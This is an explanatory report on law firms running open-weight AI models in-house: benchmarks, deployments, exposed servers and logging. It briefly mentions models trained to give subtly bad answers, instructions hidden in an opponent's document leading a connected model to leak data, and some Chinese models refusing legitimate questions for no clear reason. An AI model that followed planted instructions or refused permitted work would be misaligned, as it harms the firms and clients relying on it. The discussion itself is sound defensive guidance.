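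*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) compared twenty models on questions about 495 companies' annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% correctly. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, came third with 83.5% and made unsupported claims in 0.13% of its answers. Mistral 3, also open-weight, answered 81.3% correctly but made unsupported claims in 13% of its answers.

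People who answered the same questions scored 82.8%. Their score counts every kind of mistake, while the models' scores leave out cases where the search step failed to find the right passage, so the comparison does not show that Kimi reads accounts better than people do. Search failures accounted for 48.9% of all errors. A firm running its own model might therefore gain more from a better search program than from a larger model.

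Spörer's models date from early 2026 or before, and hosted models have improved a great deal since. In November, *K2-Horizon* compared models at finding errors in papers, a task closer to a demanding contract review than to looking up a revenue figure. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. Six open-weight models together found fewer distinct errors than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Still, GPT-6 Astra found every error in only 12% of the papers.

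These tests did not cover summaries. The closest evidence comes from the United Nations University (UNU), which is piloting local models for its own staff. It reports that Qwen and Gemma are good at turning documents found by a search into clear answers to routine questions, but do not replace hosted models for complex reasoning.

A firm could reasonably run its own model for translation and routine questions. On a difficult review, however, that model would miss roughly a third of the errors that the best hosted model finds.

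### Chinese models on an isolated machine

The three open-weight models that found the most errors in that test (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo) are all Chinese. K2-Horizon, the only one of the six from outside China, found 35.7% of the errors.

Client material could end up in China if a firm uses a Chinese company's app or API, because the company receives the text. This is the usual objection to Chinese AI. A downloaded model, however, is a file of numbers and cannot open a connection by itself. The program that runs it can, but it cannot send anything out if the machine has no route to the internet.

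A developer could train a model to give subtly bad answers on certain subjects, and running the model on an isolated machine would not prevent this. The danger seems remote for a merger of ceramics companies, but a firm advising on a dispute with a Chinese state company might take it more seriously. That firm could put the same questions to a model from another country and compare the answers. Some older file formats for models can also contain program code that runs when the file is opened, so firms should insist on a format that stores only numbers.

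Some Chinese models also refuse legitimate questions. Spörer found refusals in 0.08% of attempts, sometimes for no clear reason. The refusals depended as much on how he accessed the model as on the model itself, which suggests that some of the filtering happens on the hosts' servers. A downloaded copy may therefore refuse less often.

If a firm lets the model send email or browse the web, the machine is no longer isolated. Hidden behaviour in the model or instructions hidden in an opponent's document could then cause a leak, whichever country the model comes from.

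A client may also forbid Chinese models outright, whatever the technical arguments. Agreeing would not hurt the firm's translation work, since Cohere's Canadian model and Mistral's French one did at least as well as the best Chinese model in Cohere's test. Google's Gemma also beat Alibaba's Qwen models on contracts. The ban would mainly hurt performance on harder reviews.

### Firms that run their own

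Latham & Watkins, the second-largest US law firm by revenue, has bought several servers with Nvidia chips. It keeps them in rented data-centre space that only its own staff can enter, according to *Usa*, a summary of a Financial Times report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. Its engineers are adapting Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models. Rene Mendoza, the firm's chief information officer, said it sometimes holds client data too sensitive to entrust to any cloud supplier.

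Andersen (2026), in *Därför väljer advokatjätten att satsa miljoner på egen AI*, notes that Latham has not disclosed the cost of its own AI system. The Financial Times put the cost of such a system, including specialist staff, at tens of millions of dollars a year. Latham's revenue was $8.3 billion in its last financial year, so even $30 million would be under 0.4% of it. Few other firms could run one for so small a share of revenue, and Latham also has more than 900 technology specialists.

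Lewallen (2026) reports in *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* that even Latham still uses ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that it is building tools for setting up investment funds with the legal AI company Harvey. Latham's own servers protect only the material its lawyers choose to put on them. Somebody has to decide whether a file is too sensitive for Claude, and an associate in a hurry may not consider the question.

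Allen & Gledhill, a Singapore law firm, ruled out cloud models for client documents. It worked with a local supplier, Pand.AI, to build A&GEL, a chatbot that runs on the firm's premises and reviews, translates and summarises contracts. The firm tried several open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen 3. IMDA's *Allen & Gledhill’s GenAI Breakthrough in Legal Workflows* (2025) reports greater efficiency in early testing but gives no figures for time saved, errors or cost. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, had an interest in reporting success because its programme helped the firm find its supplier.

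The best evidence that lawyers will use an in-house tool comes from the London firm Simmons & Simmons. Saunders, in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, reports that 87% of the firm's fee earners had adopted its chatbot, Percy, within a year of its launch in late 2023. Percy sits entirely within the firm's own network. Saunders does not define adoption, so the figure may include lawyers who tried Percy only once. Hosted models were also much weaker then, so a new in-house tool would face stronger competition today.

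Smaller firms are starting to buy ready-made systems. In October 2026 the supplier Ridger installed one at Shum Wong & Co., a Hong Kong law firm that had set aside space for a single equipment rack in its new office. Ridger's press release, *Anchored in Data Sovereignty, the Engagement Enables the Legal Sector to Adopt* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), lists contract review, legal research and translation among the uses but gives no price or results.

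Only one deployment, at an insurance group, has figures for both cost and quality. Valletta Software, which built the system, reports that it costs 81% less over three years and that the hardware paid for itself in 3.9 months. Users accepted 93.4% of its answers, against 94.6% for what was presumably the hosted alternative. Valletta is reporting on its own work, and users may accept incorrect answers.

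An insurer that asks very many routine questions may well save that much, but a small law firm probably would not. A $20,000 server that replaced ten lawyers' $30-a-month subscriptions would take more than five and a half years to pay for itself, even if electricity and maintenance were free. A firm that size would be buying the server for confidentiality, and might do better to put one small model on a good laptop and use it only for the most sensitive documents.

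### Servers left open to the internet

Running a model in-house avoids sending material to an outside provider, but a configuration mistake can let outsiders in. Ollama, a program for running models locally, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets colleagues use it from their own computers, but if the firewall does not block outside traffic, anyone on the internet can use it too, without a password.

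Over 293 days, security researchers at SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* places 56% on telecom networks that include home internet connections, so many probably belong to hobbyists. The report does not identify any law or accounting firm.

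AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports that a researcher counted about 25,000 exposed servers in April 2026, 22 times the 1,139 that the security company Cisco Talos had found in September 2025. The researcher and SentinelLABS probably just searched more thoroughly than Cisco did, since SentinelLABS's scan was running during that same September and found 23,000 persistent servers.

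A stranger who finds an open server cannot normally read what other people have typed, because the model keeps nothing between requests. But if the server can also search the firm's documents, the stranger can ask it to summarise them. SentinelLABS found combinations of models on some servers that suggest document search, but did not report reading anyone's files.

It also found that 48% of the servers could use tools, meaning the model can call other software to run code or fetch data. That figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama reports this ability for any model that supports it, whether or not anyone has connected a tool.

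Employers may not know about some open servers. OECD's *Enterprise Use of Generative AI Tools Raises Data Security Risks*, another AI-generated entry, cites 2025 research by the security companies Harmonic and Netskope that found employees setting up on-premise AI platforms without approval. An associate who installs Ollama to protect a client, then changes the setting so they can reach it from home, could expose more than they would have by using ChatGPT.

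Protecting the model from outside access takes little work. The firm should require a login for the model, block outside traffic at the firewall, and have someone try to reach the server from a phone on mobile data. It should repeat the test after every change to the network.

### Logs, colleagues and updates

The chat program used with an in-house model usually stores conversations, and many firms will want it to. The insurer's system records each user's identity, the documents the search found and the model's answer, so that staff can later work out why the model gave that answer. Such a log may hold the most sensitive parts of every matter in one place. The firm also has to decide for itself how long to keep the log, and it is responsible for obeying any preservation order.

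Administrators can read the log unless the firm encrypts it or splits access among them. Barriers between client teams need the same care as with Copilot. The insurer's system applies each user's access rights when it searches for documents, so the model never receives text the user isn't allowed to open.

The main disadvantage of doing without a provider is that the firm has to handle software updates itself. A law firm could be running SGLang, the program through which the intruder got into NEAR AI. A hosting company has staff who watch for security flaws in such programs, though at NEAR AI they did not prevent the break-in. A firm whose only engineer is on holiday may leave a known flaw unfixed for weeks. Disconnecting the machine from the internet makes the flaw much harder to exploit, but someone then has to transfer the updates by hand.

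An isolated server also does not stop associates from using a better public tool on their phones. Open-weight models perform worse than hosted ones on hard tasks, by enough for staff to notice, and people who found an approved tool worse have gone back to public ones before. A firm can reduce the temptation by also providing an enterprise account for material that its clients allow on one. It could then reserve its own server for the few files that clients do not want any provider to receive.
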